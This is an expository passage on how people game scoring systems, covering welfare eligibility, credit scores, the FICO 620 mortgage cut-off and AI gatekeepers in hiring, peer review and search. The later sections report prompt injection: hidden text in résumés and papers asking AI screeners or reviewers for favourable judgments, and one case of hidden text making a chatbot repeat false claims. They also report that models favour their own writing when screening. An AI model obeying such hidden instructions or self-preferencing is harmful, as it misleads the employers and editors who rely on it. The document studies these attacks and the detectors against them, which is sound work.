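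The average gain was less than one point. Many people ignore messages from lenders, so the effect on those who looked was presumably larger. With 1,531 people, the St Louis experiment had a margin of error of several points either way, too wide to detect a change of this size. In a survey, borrowers who had received the messages were also less likely to overestimate their own scores. This suggests that some people pay late because they overestimate their credit and think it can withstand the damage.

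Fewer late payments count as improvement rather than gaming, though some borrowers may have paid with payday loans. That seems an unlikely explanation for a fall in late payments across so many people. A stronger doubt is that a message from a student lender may also remind borrowers that a payment is due, whatever it says about scores.

### When disclosure leads to gaming and when to improvement

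| Experiment | What people learned | Easiest way to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The exact weights on their behaviour | Make more calls, send fewer texts | Gaming, and larger errors |
| St Louis | That a loan could build their credit | Take the loan and keep up the payments | No average gain, and missed payments on other debts |
| Student loans | That they could see their score | Pay on time | Fewer late payments and slightly higher scores |

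These experiments differ in country, stakes and participants, so the comparison between them is not randomised. Still, what people could most easily do with the information seems to matter more than how much they learned. The Kenyan rule rewarded calls and texts, which have nothing to do with what makes a person's income high, whereas most of a student borrower's obvious options involve paying bills. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model of the choice between gaming and improvement leaves out the case in which one option is both easier and more effective, because the answer is obvious. For a borrower who knows no tricks and can afford the bill, paying on time may be that case.

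This also explains why vague information can be enough. Most people know that late payments are bad, so a student borrower could act on a disappointing score without knowing the formula. The Kenyans who knew only what the model was meant to detect had no such common knowledge and tended to guess wrong. Knowing the exact weights therefore helps most when the right move isn't obvious, and in a credit score that is often true of the inputs that are easiest to game, such as the balance on the day a statement closes. If that is right, a lender that wants borrowers to improve gets most of the benefit from telling them their score and reminding them to pay on time, while a detailed simulator mostly helps people who want a few points quickly. A randomised trial could check this by giving a simulator to half of a lender's customers and comparing default rates. If people mainly used the simulator to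 game their scores, those who had it would default more often than those without it at the same score.

The answer might depend on the stakes. The message didn't affect any loan decision for the student borrowers, while the Kenyans could earn money within the week. An applicant who needs a mortgage next month is more like the Kenyans, even if she learns only her score, because a month of on-time payments can't repair a bad history, but a purchased account might.

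The reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit fall between these cases. If the reason is missed payments, the applicant can do little except pay or lie about the debt. If the reason is that her balances are too high for her limits, she may pay down her cards, but she may also open a credit line she will never use.

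## Scores with published formulas or fixed cut-offs

The Kenyan participants could earn about $10 from models that ran for a few weeks. Colombia unintentionally ran a much larger test. From 1994 it used a score to decide which poor families could get subsidised health insurance. The local officials who collected the data did not have the formula for more than three years, until the central government gave it to them.

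Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. The score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100 and combined about 24 answers on schooling, income, household members, housing and utilities. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified. Municipal staff asked the questions door to door and entered the answers into software supplied by the central government. Each municipality chose when to hold its interviews.

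At first, politicians used that choice. Many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews clustered around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since families did need an interview before they could get any benefits.

Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, clearly more people scored just under the cut-off than just over it, and the gap grew until 2003. The surges of interviews before elections disappeared. Once officials knew the formula, they could offer voters a qualifying score instead of just an interview, and they started doing so within months.

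### What a break at the cut-off means

A family's score adds up many small facts, and families scoring 47 differ little from families scoring 48, so without interference the number of people at each score should rise or fall gradually. Economists check this by fitting one smooth curve to the counts below the cut-off and another to the counts above it. If the curves don't meet at the cut-off, something has moved people across it.

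Suppose honest interviews would put 10,000 people at every score from 45 to 50. Officials then move 3,000 people from each of 48, 49 and 50, spread evenly over 45, 46 and 47. Each lower score now has 13,000 people and each higher score has 7,000. The difference is 6,000, twice the 3,000 moved from each higher score, because each person moved adds one to a lower count and takes one from a higher count.

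The test finds only people whose scores fall near the cut-off of 47, so Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers gave identical subtotals for all four parts of the score. The places and months with the most duplicates contained about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk, and all with a score of 31, which is too far below 47 to show up as a break there.

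According to the theory section, scores should pile up near the cut-off, and the width of the pile-up depends on how hard it is to move a score by a point. An official at a keyboard can move a score another point with almost no effort, which may be why so many of the copied answers gave scores well past the cut-off. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the result.

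### Ruling out other causes

Other factors could have put people below 47. Camacho and Conover checked whether the formula itself produces more scores there by working through its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and found no break anywhere. Colombia also had a recession in 1999, when output fell by 4.2%, and municipalities may have got better at finding poor neighbourhoods. Either change should lower scores across the whole distribution, without causing a sharp drop in the number of people at exactly 47.

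The best check came from household surveys taken in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Camacho and Conover applied the official formula to the survey answers, which gave them scores for people in the same country who had nothing to gain from a low score. The 1993 survey scores closely matched the official scores for 1994. By 2003 the official scores had drifted towards poverty and had a sharp break at 47, while the survey scores had no break. The surveys were much smaller, at 9,000 to 20,000 households, and their wording differed a little, but neither difference would hide such a sharp break. The number of interviews in poor and less poor neighbourhoods also stayed fairly steady, which counts against the idea that officials had simply become better at finding the poor.

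### Who lowered the scores

The cluster of 45,000 points to officials, because no household could have arranged it. Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes by lowering scores:

share of ineligible people helped = (value of winning × response of votes × benefit per voter × share of people above the cut-off) ÷ cost of cheating

The release of the formula made cheating easier, because officials no longer had to guess which answers would give a family a score under 47. An extra vote is worth more in a close race, so cheating should be more common there, and it was. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could run for other posts and their parties could win again. The break in each municipality is the share of interviews in the three points below the cut-off minus the share in the three points above, divided by three. In the six months before an election, a one standard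 deviation increase in the closeness of the previous race went with a break 0.18 standard deviations larger. Closeness was not linked to the size of the break in the preceding half-year, or in the same months a year earlier. Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller breaks, but these links are weak, and the municipalities differ in other ways.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. That money could have paid for people who were under the cut-off. They concede that the manipulation may have done some good if the people it helped were in need, in which case the score was a poor measure of need.

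From 2003, Colombia used a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and limited interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals manipulated the new version despite the secrecy, according to 2008 work by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Georgian households ask for a second interview

In the country of Georgia, households themselves gamed their welfare scores. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a monthly benefit that falls in steps as a household's score rises. The largest drop, at a score of 65,000, is about 30 lari per person. A family of four would lose 120 lari a month, when the average household near the cut-off had an income of 288 lari, or about $100.

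The distribution of scores from first interviews is smooth around the 65,000 cut-off, but final scores bunch just under it. Households could request another interview after a year, and about 30% of those just over the cut-off did so, compared with about 10% of those just under it. The rate of repeat interviews started by the welfare agency did not jump at the cut-off, so the bunching came from the households' requests. Just under half of the requests led to a higher benefit.

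McConnell and Millán-Quijano had every answer from both interviews. Households that had asked for a second interview were much more likely to have lost their livestock since the first visit than households that the agency re-interviewed on its own initiative. Their land and the quality of their houses had not changed. A family can sell a cow or take it to a neighbour before the inspector comes, but it can't do that with a field. This is the clearest support so far for the prediction that people game the inputs that are easiest to change. Households could do this without knowing the formula, because anyone can guess that a cow counts as wealth. Even the researchers did not have the weights.

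Honest appeals may explain some of the bunching, however. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation, but families have good reason to appeal a score that is wrongly high and no reason to appeal one that is wrongly low. Suppose 1,000 households first score just under the line and 1,000 just over it. If 100 of those under the line and 300 of those over it ask for a new interview, and their new scores scatter widely in both directions, about 900 households remain just under the line and 700 just over it, plus a few newcomers on each side. The distribution now has a break even though nobody lied. The missing livestock is better evidence of deceit, but families who really had sold their animals also had a good reason to ask for a new interview.

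The households that the cut-off prompted to ask for another interview were poorer than their neighbours, more rural and more often headed by a woman. They also took a risk, because the agency suspends all benefits for at least a year if the interviewer judges the answers unreliable. Their requests cost the state about 109,000 lari ($38,000) a month, including the extra interviews, which is a quarter of what it had first awarded to households scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano consider this a lower bound.

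### Mortgages on either side of 620

A fixed cut-off can also change how people use a score, even when nobody manipulates the data. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told US mortgage lenders to be cautious about borrowers with FICO scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) compared loans just above and just below that cut-off, using more than a million subprime home loans made between 2001 and 2006.

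Lenders had sold all of these loans to investors, who pooled them into bonds, a process called securitisation. The investors knew a borrower's score and the terms of the loan, but not what a loan officer might have learned by asking how secure the borrower's job was. Keys and colleagues argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored 620 than to those who scored 619, so a lender that expected to sell a loan at 620 had less reason to ask.

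The pattern was clearest in low-documentation loans, for which borrowers provided little or no proof of income. About twice as many of these loans were just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted within two years 10% to 25% more often than those just below, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. On an average default rate of 5%, that is a difference of between half a percentage point and just over one point. For loans with full documentation, the number of loans doubled at 600 instead, and defaults did not jump there. This fits the argument because lenders had less left to find out about these borrowers.

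Borrowers gaming their scores would also produce a pile-up just above a cut-off. But FICO scores in the whole population have no break at 620, so only the loans had a surplus there. The pattern already existed in 2001, about five years before RCA sold its first tradeline. Keys and colleagues add that raising a score legitimately takes three to six months, while the gap in defaults came back quickly after New Jersey and Georgia repealed strict lending laws.

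### The dispute over 620

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers more carefully below 620 but dispute the reason. Data on sold loans alone can't show whether a loan at 620 was more likely to be sold, so they used records that also include loans lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, and again at 660, but the share of loans sold did not.

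The cut-offs at 620 and 660 have been traced to instructions for lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then built these cut-offs into the software that most lenders used, even for loans they planned to keep rather than sell. A borrower with a score of 619 was more likely than one with 620 to be passed to a human underwriter.

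Bubb and Kaufman also explain why a lender that bears all the losses might want such a rule. Suppose a loan is $200,000, defaulters repay nothing, and a thorough check costs $1,000 and catches one in ten of the people who would default. The check pays for itself only if the borrower's chance of default is above 5%, since 5% × 10% × $200,000 = $1,000. Borrowers slightly riskier than that get the check, which lowers their default rate to about 4.5%, while slightly safer borrowers get no check and default at about 5%. The default rate is therefore about a tenth higher just on the safer side of the cut-off, even though the lender keeps all its loans.

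This example gives the low end of the gap in defaults that Keys and colleagues found, but it can't explain why the number of loans doubled, because the check turns away only one applicant in 200. Part of the doubling may come from the focus on low-documentation loans. A lender that looks harder at a borrower who scores 619 may ask for payslips, and the loan then no longer counts as low-documentation. Bubb and Kaufman argue that choosing loans by paperwork therefore biases the comparison.

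The two sides also disagree about the state laws. Keys and colleagues believe the laws made loans harder to sell, and the gap in defaults shrank while they were in force. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect on the share of loans sold and point out that the laws restricted risky lending directly.

Keys and colleagues replied that pooling loans bought by private investors with loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had hidden the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets were not separate. They also found the jump in defaults among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then used data on sold and kept loans and concluded that securitisation did affect the screening of low-documentation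 subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

For the mortgage market as a whole, Bubb and Kaufman have the better case, because loan sales can't explain a jump in defaults where sales themselves didn't jump. The narrower claim about low-documentation subprime loans is still open. Both sides agree that lenders took less care just above a round number, so a borrower with a score of 620 was a worse risk than one with 619.

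### Default models when lenders stop asking

Seru and Vig, who worked on the 620 study, also ran a test with Rajan that doesn't depend on a cut-off. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), they fitted a default model to subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, when investors bought about 35% of such loans. They then used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when that share averaged about 70%.

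The model predicted too few defaults every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, about 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The gap was 14.7 points for 2005 and 25.5 for 2006. Refitting the model with all earlier loans reduced the 2005 and 2006 gaps to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the borrowers. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 14 of them would default. In 1998 a loan officer interviews them all, spots eight of the 14 and refuses them. The lender makes 92 loans, six go bad, and a model fitted to those loans predicts a 6.5% default rate for this score. By 2004 the lender plans to sell its loans and skips the interviews. It lends to all of a similar group of 100 applicants, and 14% default. The score still measures the same thing, but the 6.5% rate depended on interviews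 that the lender no longer does.

Lenders also came to base interest rates more on the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. These two numbers explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation spread.

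Falling house prices raised defaults on the later loans, but they do not explain the model's large error on the 2004 loans, because national prices kept rising for two years after those loans were made. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and included the price changes that followed, about half of the error remained. They also fitted models to low-documentation loans from 1997 onwards and used them to predict defaults on such loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average error was close to zero.

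The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, the people a lender would have learned most about from a loan officer's questions. They were also larger for low-documentation loans made from 2003 on, but not for those made in 2001 and 2002. House prices alone can't easily explain this pattern. But the evidence comes from one boom, in which lenders also loosened other terms, so it can't show exactly how much of the error was due to securitisation. Rajan and colleagues present the errors as a case of the Lucas critique, in which lenders rather than borrowers adjusted to the model. Rating agencies used similar models, and in November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%.

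### When the law deletes a bankruptcy

Loan officers' knowledge dropped out of the mortgage market because nobody wanted to pay for it, but information also leaves credit files by law. US credit bureaus must stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years, and *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) uses this rule to measure the effects of removing the record. The people in the study did not choose when the record disappeared, and their finances had no reason to change on that date, so the comparison is much cleaner than one based on people who wash their credit files.

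Musto had Experian files for about 44,000 people who had been through Chapter 7, the type of bankruptcy that cancels most debts, and for 20,000 people with no bankruptcy on file. He ranked the first group's FICO scores against those of the second, then compared the change in rank in the tenth year after bankruptcy with the usual change in other years.

| Rank the year before deletion | Extra rise in the tenth year |
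|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.4 percentile points (could be chance) |
| 10–20% | 1.1 |
| 20–30% | 3.2 |
| 30–40% | 10.0 |
| 40–50% | 19.3 |

Deleting the bankruptcy record helped people with otherwise good files most, because the bankruptcy was the main thing holding their scores down. People with recent missed payments gained almost nothing. Lenders responded within months. In the best-ranked group, card limits rose by an extra $1,800 or so on average in the tenth year. The middle group gained about one extra card for every four people that year and nearly one for every two the next year.

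In a smaller set of monthly files, the gain in scores disappeared within about a year. Musto also followed 2,888 people whose bankruptcies disappeared by April 1996. At that point, their scores were six points higher than predicted from their July 1994 scores, which still counted the bankruptcy. By September 1997, their scores were eight points lower than predicted. These people owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a debt.

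New cards and applications automatically lower a FICO score, so the late payments are better evidence of increased risk than the fall in scores. Musto concludes that the deletion led lenders to extend too much credit, which made people riskier. The timing fits, because the extra delinquency appeared only after the extra debt. But the long-run test compares former bankrupts with people who had never been bankrupt and had the same score at the start. If the score gave too little weight to past bankruptcy, some of the difference may come from the bankruptcy rather than the new credit.

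The law requires this deletion to give people a second chance. Musto points out that the prospect of deletion may encourage people to keep a clean record for ten years so that they benefit when the bankruptcy disappears, but it also makes the consequences of filing for bankruptcy less severe.

A later study, *Bad Credit, No Problem*, confirmed that card limits and borrowing rise sharply when a bankruptcy leaves the file. It also linked bankruptcy records to tax data and found that the deletion had no effect on people's employment or earnings. Among people with similar visible records, a hidden bankruptcy still strongly predicted trouble with credit, but it did not predict how they would do at work.

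## Manipulation of AI gatekeepers so far

In Musto's study, lenders lost a piece of information on a date fixed by law. Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short digital jobs, lost one almost as suddenly on 19 April 2023, when the site gave some paying members a button that writes a cover letter tailored to the job advertisement. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Although people, not AI systems, chose whom to hire, the site recorded every application, price and hiring decision, so its data provide the clearest measurements so far of how readily available AI writing affects a screening process.

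### What a cover letter used to show

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the site and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the advertisement and understood the task. Five of the questions concerned tailoring and counted double, and a letter got zero on all five if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another of their own. Total scores ran from 0 to 18.

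Before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of winning a job with a budget of $30 to $250 as much as bidding about $26 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth about $15. Scores had also spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value per point fell from about $9 to about $3.

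The letters had been informative because they took effort. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing, and the same worker wrote a more tailored letter when they took longer. Effort also predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Economists call this a costly signal, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence in which able people can produce the signal more easily than others. After AI tools spread, how tailored a letter was no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored.

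Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires. The simulation models an extreme case, since employers in 2024 were still paying something for a better letter.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined employers' behavior after the button appeared, using 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and also affected letters that workers had written without the button. Experienced employers changed their behavior more than inexperienced ones. The correlation between replies and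 the site's reputation score, which reflects past work, rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though five months may be too short to show one.

Able newcomers are most likely to lose from this shift, because they have no past work to point to and their letters no longer set them apart. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so reputation is a poor replacement for letters.

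The pattern fits Frankel and Kartik's account of unequal gaming. Between the two periods, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 and the standard deviation from 3.0 to 4.6. The scores probably spread out because some workers used AI and others didn't, so a high score partly reflected who had the tool. If everyone had used AI equally well, the scores should have bunched together.

Other evidence points the same way but is less dramatic. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an experimental study described by Columbia Business School, found that generative AI cut evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who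 learned about the AI use valued good human-written letters more.

### Applicants and screeners with the same tools

Estimates of how many applicants use AI depend on the question. In late 2024, 39% of 3,290 candidates surveyed by the research firm Gartner (2025) said they had used it while applying, about half of them for a résumé or cover letter. The job site iHire found that 29% of job seekers had used it to write or customise a résumé or cover letter by July 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that three in four Americans use it to "polish" applications. Applications through LinkedIn also rose by more than 45% in a year, and coding jobs on Freelancer.com drew an average of 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, compared with 29 before.

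Figures for employers vary even more. The Star (2025) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that about 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that only 25% of hiring managers surveyed by Greenhouse, a hiring software vendor, use AI to screen applicants. *AI Misconceptions and Recruiting Reality Checks* (2025), from the vendor Survale, reports that about 20% of employers used AI recruiting tools in 2024, mostly for messages and scheduling. Some of these counts probably include old keyword filters. AI screening is clearly common, but the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often a language model judges a candidate.

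Where a model does judge, it may favour AI-written text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had several models rewrite only the summary at the top, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate. They measured

bias = P(model picks its own text) − P(model picks the other text)

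after adjusting for the quality of the writing. For the major models the bias was 67% to 82%. The two probabilities add up to 1, so those models picked their own version about 84% to 91% of the time.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Real effects are probably smaller, since the models saw only the two summaries, with no job description or work history. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Xu and colleagues reduced the models' bias toward their own writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by adding votes from smaller models that showed less of the bias.

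An applicant can benefit from this bias without knowing about it or intending to game anything. They may not need to use the same model as the employer either. Two of the models that Xu and colleagues tested closely, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, showed no consistent preference for their own text over other models' text, which suggests any popular chatbot might work. Applicants who write their own summaries lose out, much as borrowers without a parent's credit card lose out to those who have one.

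### Text that only software reads

Some applicants add text that only software will read, for example in tiny type or in the same colour as the page. Fortune (2024) describes this as an old trick for getting past keyword filters. The newer version is prompt injection, in which the hidden text contains instructions that an AI system may follow as if they came from its user.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count. The researchers ran a detector on 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and it flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In the data set that goes back furthest, the flagged share was 0.6% to 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was only skills, experience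 or phrases from the job advertisement. Roughly one in 1,400 of all the résumés contained instructions aimed at a language model.

The true share could be somewhat lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound, or much higher. About 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms, which would reduce the figure. But the detector may also have missed cases. Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such résumés, three times the share they measured.

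Other figures range widely. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, though its head of AI told The Independent that the share of all résumés is probably in single digits. Greenhouse found it in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur, but 41% of job seekers in a Greenhouse survey that November said they had used prompt injection. The two Greenhouse figures are consistent only if those people used it in about one application in 40, or if many of them took the question to cover ordinary tailoring of a résumé.

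Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the hireEZ study, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the share of résumés with hidden text in hireEZ's newer data fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. If both figures are right, hireEZ must have been handling around ten times as many résumés by the end, so the rise mostly reflects the company's growth. Kingery also reports that TikTok and YouTube videos teach the trick and that free templates generate the text, so some applicants may not know that their template contains it.

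Nobody has measured whether hidden text helps applicants get real jobs. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't test it on live systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion helped when few people used it and the candidates were similar, but stopped helping once it was widespread.

Hidden text in résumés is cheaper to detect than manipulation of credit files. Zhang and colleagues used a detector that finds text a person couldn't see, then has a language model judge only those passages, at a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. A more thorough detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, costs a little over one cent per résumé and gives fewer false alarms. hireEZ now uses both. General-purpose detectors did badly because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. Two of them caught 7% and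 5% of the cases, and a third caught 87% but also flagged almost every honest résumé.

In a batch of 10,000 résumés, the cheap detector would flag about 120, about 17 of them by mistake, typically because of a watermark or a decorative element. So rejecting everyone it flags would hurt some honest people. An employer could avoid that by having its software ignore text that a human reader can't see. A credit bureau can't do the same, because a rented account looks the same to people and to software.

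### Papers with instructions for their reviewers

Researchers began using chatbots to help write peer reviews soon after ChatGPT appeared. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at four AI conferences. Conferences then adopted AI officially. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received a clearly labelled AI review. These reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers, but senior committee members could read them.

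In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before publication, contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 papers, one more than the newspaper had. Searches of four other preprint sites found none. Many of the 18 used nearly identical text, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The count is a minimum, because an author could hide text in a conference submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

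One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because all 18 contained requests for praise, whereas a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd request.

The hidden requests may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of them on a language model, which ignored the request to leave out criticism and would have given a very high rating without them. In Lin's test, they made no difference when the user had asked for a critical review. But other injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99 in an experiment that Lin cites. Wang and colleagues report that some AI reviewers resist such attacks much better than others.

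Rewriting a paper is harder to detect than hiding text in it, and it also raises the paper's score from AI reviewers. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, Yang and colleagues repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the methods, data or results. The attack succeeded 75% of the time and added 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Baumann and colleagues gained a smaller 0.45 points from rewriting. When Dycke and Gurevych instead made 391 edits that broke the scientific reasoning in published papers, the AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after harmless edits.

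In these experiments, the gatekeeper gives weight to what is easy to change and little to what it should be judging. The experiments don't show that any paper got into a conference this way, and Wang and colleagues say that evidence of changed decisions is limited. The closest evidence is an estimate by Russo Latona and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also cite, that papers with an AI-assisted review at a 2024 conference were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. That estimate covers lenient reviews whether or not the author did anything to encourage them.

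Conference organisers have responded with penalties. In its 2026 rules, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) threatened authors with rejection for prompt injection. It described the rejections as "cascading", so one offence can lead to the rejection of more than one of an author's papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) says it rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. Journals' policies on AI in peer review vary more. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals ban it, 32% allow limited use and 22% give no guidance.

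ICML has also used hidden instructions, as authors had, but against reviewers. It assigned each reviewer one of two policies, and its *LLM Policy* warned that breaking the assigned one could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own submissions. It then hid instructions in the papers it sent out, so that a review written by a chatbot would contain telltale phrases. ICML announced the results on 18 March in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). It rejected 497 papers, roughly 2% of submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Every paper normally needs an author who reviews for the conference, so when one author broke the rule, innocent co-authors lost their paper too.

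This test is much more reliable than guessing from style. In tests by Rao and colleagues, one kind of marker appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews. An ordinary AI text detector gave its maximum score to 28% of 969 papers at another conference when given whole papers, but to 13% when given the same papers in short pieces. ICML concedes that its method is not difficult to get around. It catches reviewers who paste in the whole file without checking.

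### Pages that want to be cited

AI search engines answer questions in their own words and cite a few web pages. This matters to website owners because fewer people now click through to their pages. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. Rewriting pages so that AI answers will use them is called generative engine optimisation.

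Lin recounts that in March 2023, a month after Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make the chatbot repeat false information. Researchers have since shown in experiments that inserted text can move a product up a chatbot's recommendations.

It is less clear whether ordinary rewriting works. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) lists the usual methods, such as adding keywords from the query, replacing vague statements with statistics and writing in a more authoritative tone. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes a recent benchmark in which most methods were useless or harmful, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked. The same paper finds that a page's place in classic search results is a poor guide to whether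 AI engines retrieve it, so the benefit of search engine optimisation doesn't mean that AI engines copy those rankings.

A page can fail to influence an AI answer at several points. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes choosing a page as a source from using its content in the answer. It analyses 602 questions put to ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, which produced 21,143 citations. A cited page may still contribute none of its facts or wording to the answer. Some pages fail because of faults such as broken code or text so long that the system cuts off the relevant part. Repairing those faults is closer to improvement than to gaming, since the engine then reads what the page says.

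The 2025 study of what engines like helps tell the two apart because it measures both how visible a page becomes and how useful the whole answer is. A change that raises visibility but makes the answer worse is gaming in the sense used here. Credit scorers can apply the same test only after they have seen which borrowers default.

AI engines also strongly favor third-party coverage over a company's own pages, according to audits that *What Drives AI Citations?* reviews. This makes manipulation harder, whether or not the developers intended it to, because a company can rewrite its own website in an afternoon but has to persuade or pay someone else to write about it. The audits also found that news citations go to a small number of outlets, so honest small publishers may be harmed too.

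| | Hiring | Peer review | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper in use | Half of surveyed US firms used AI in hiring by October 2024 | Private use by reviewers from about 2023, official AI reviews at AAAI-26 | Early 2023 |
| Gaming first documented | Hidden keywords in résumés from 2019, before AI screening was common | July 2025 | March 2023 |
| Sellers and teachers | Videos, free templates, paid application tools | Wording that authors copied from one another | The existing search optimisation trade |
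| Main response | Detecting hidden text, more weight on work history | Disclosure rules, hidden markers, rejected papers | Engines lean on third-party sources |

Paid services have played a smaller part here than in credit score gaming. Survale found in 2025 that only 3% of candidates used platforms that apply for jobs on their behalf. Freelancer.com's own paid membership included the tool that made cover letters on the site less informative. That tool went further than FICO's simulator, which only shows people what to do.

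### How often the models change

AI models are replaced much faster than credit scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues tested its successor, GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues ran their detectors on GPT-5, and by 2026 researchers were testing GPT-5.2 as a peer reviewer. In a similar period, US mortgage lenders were still waiting for permission to use a score from 2017.

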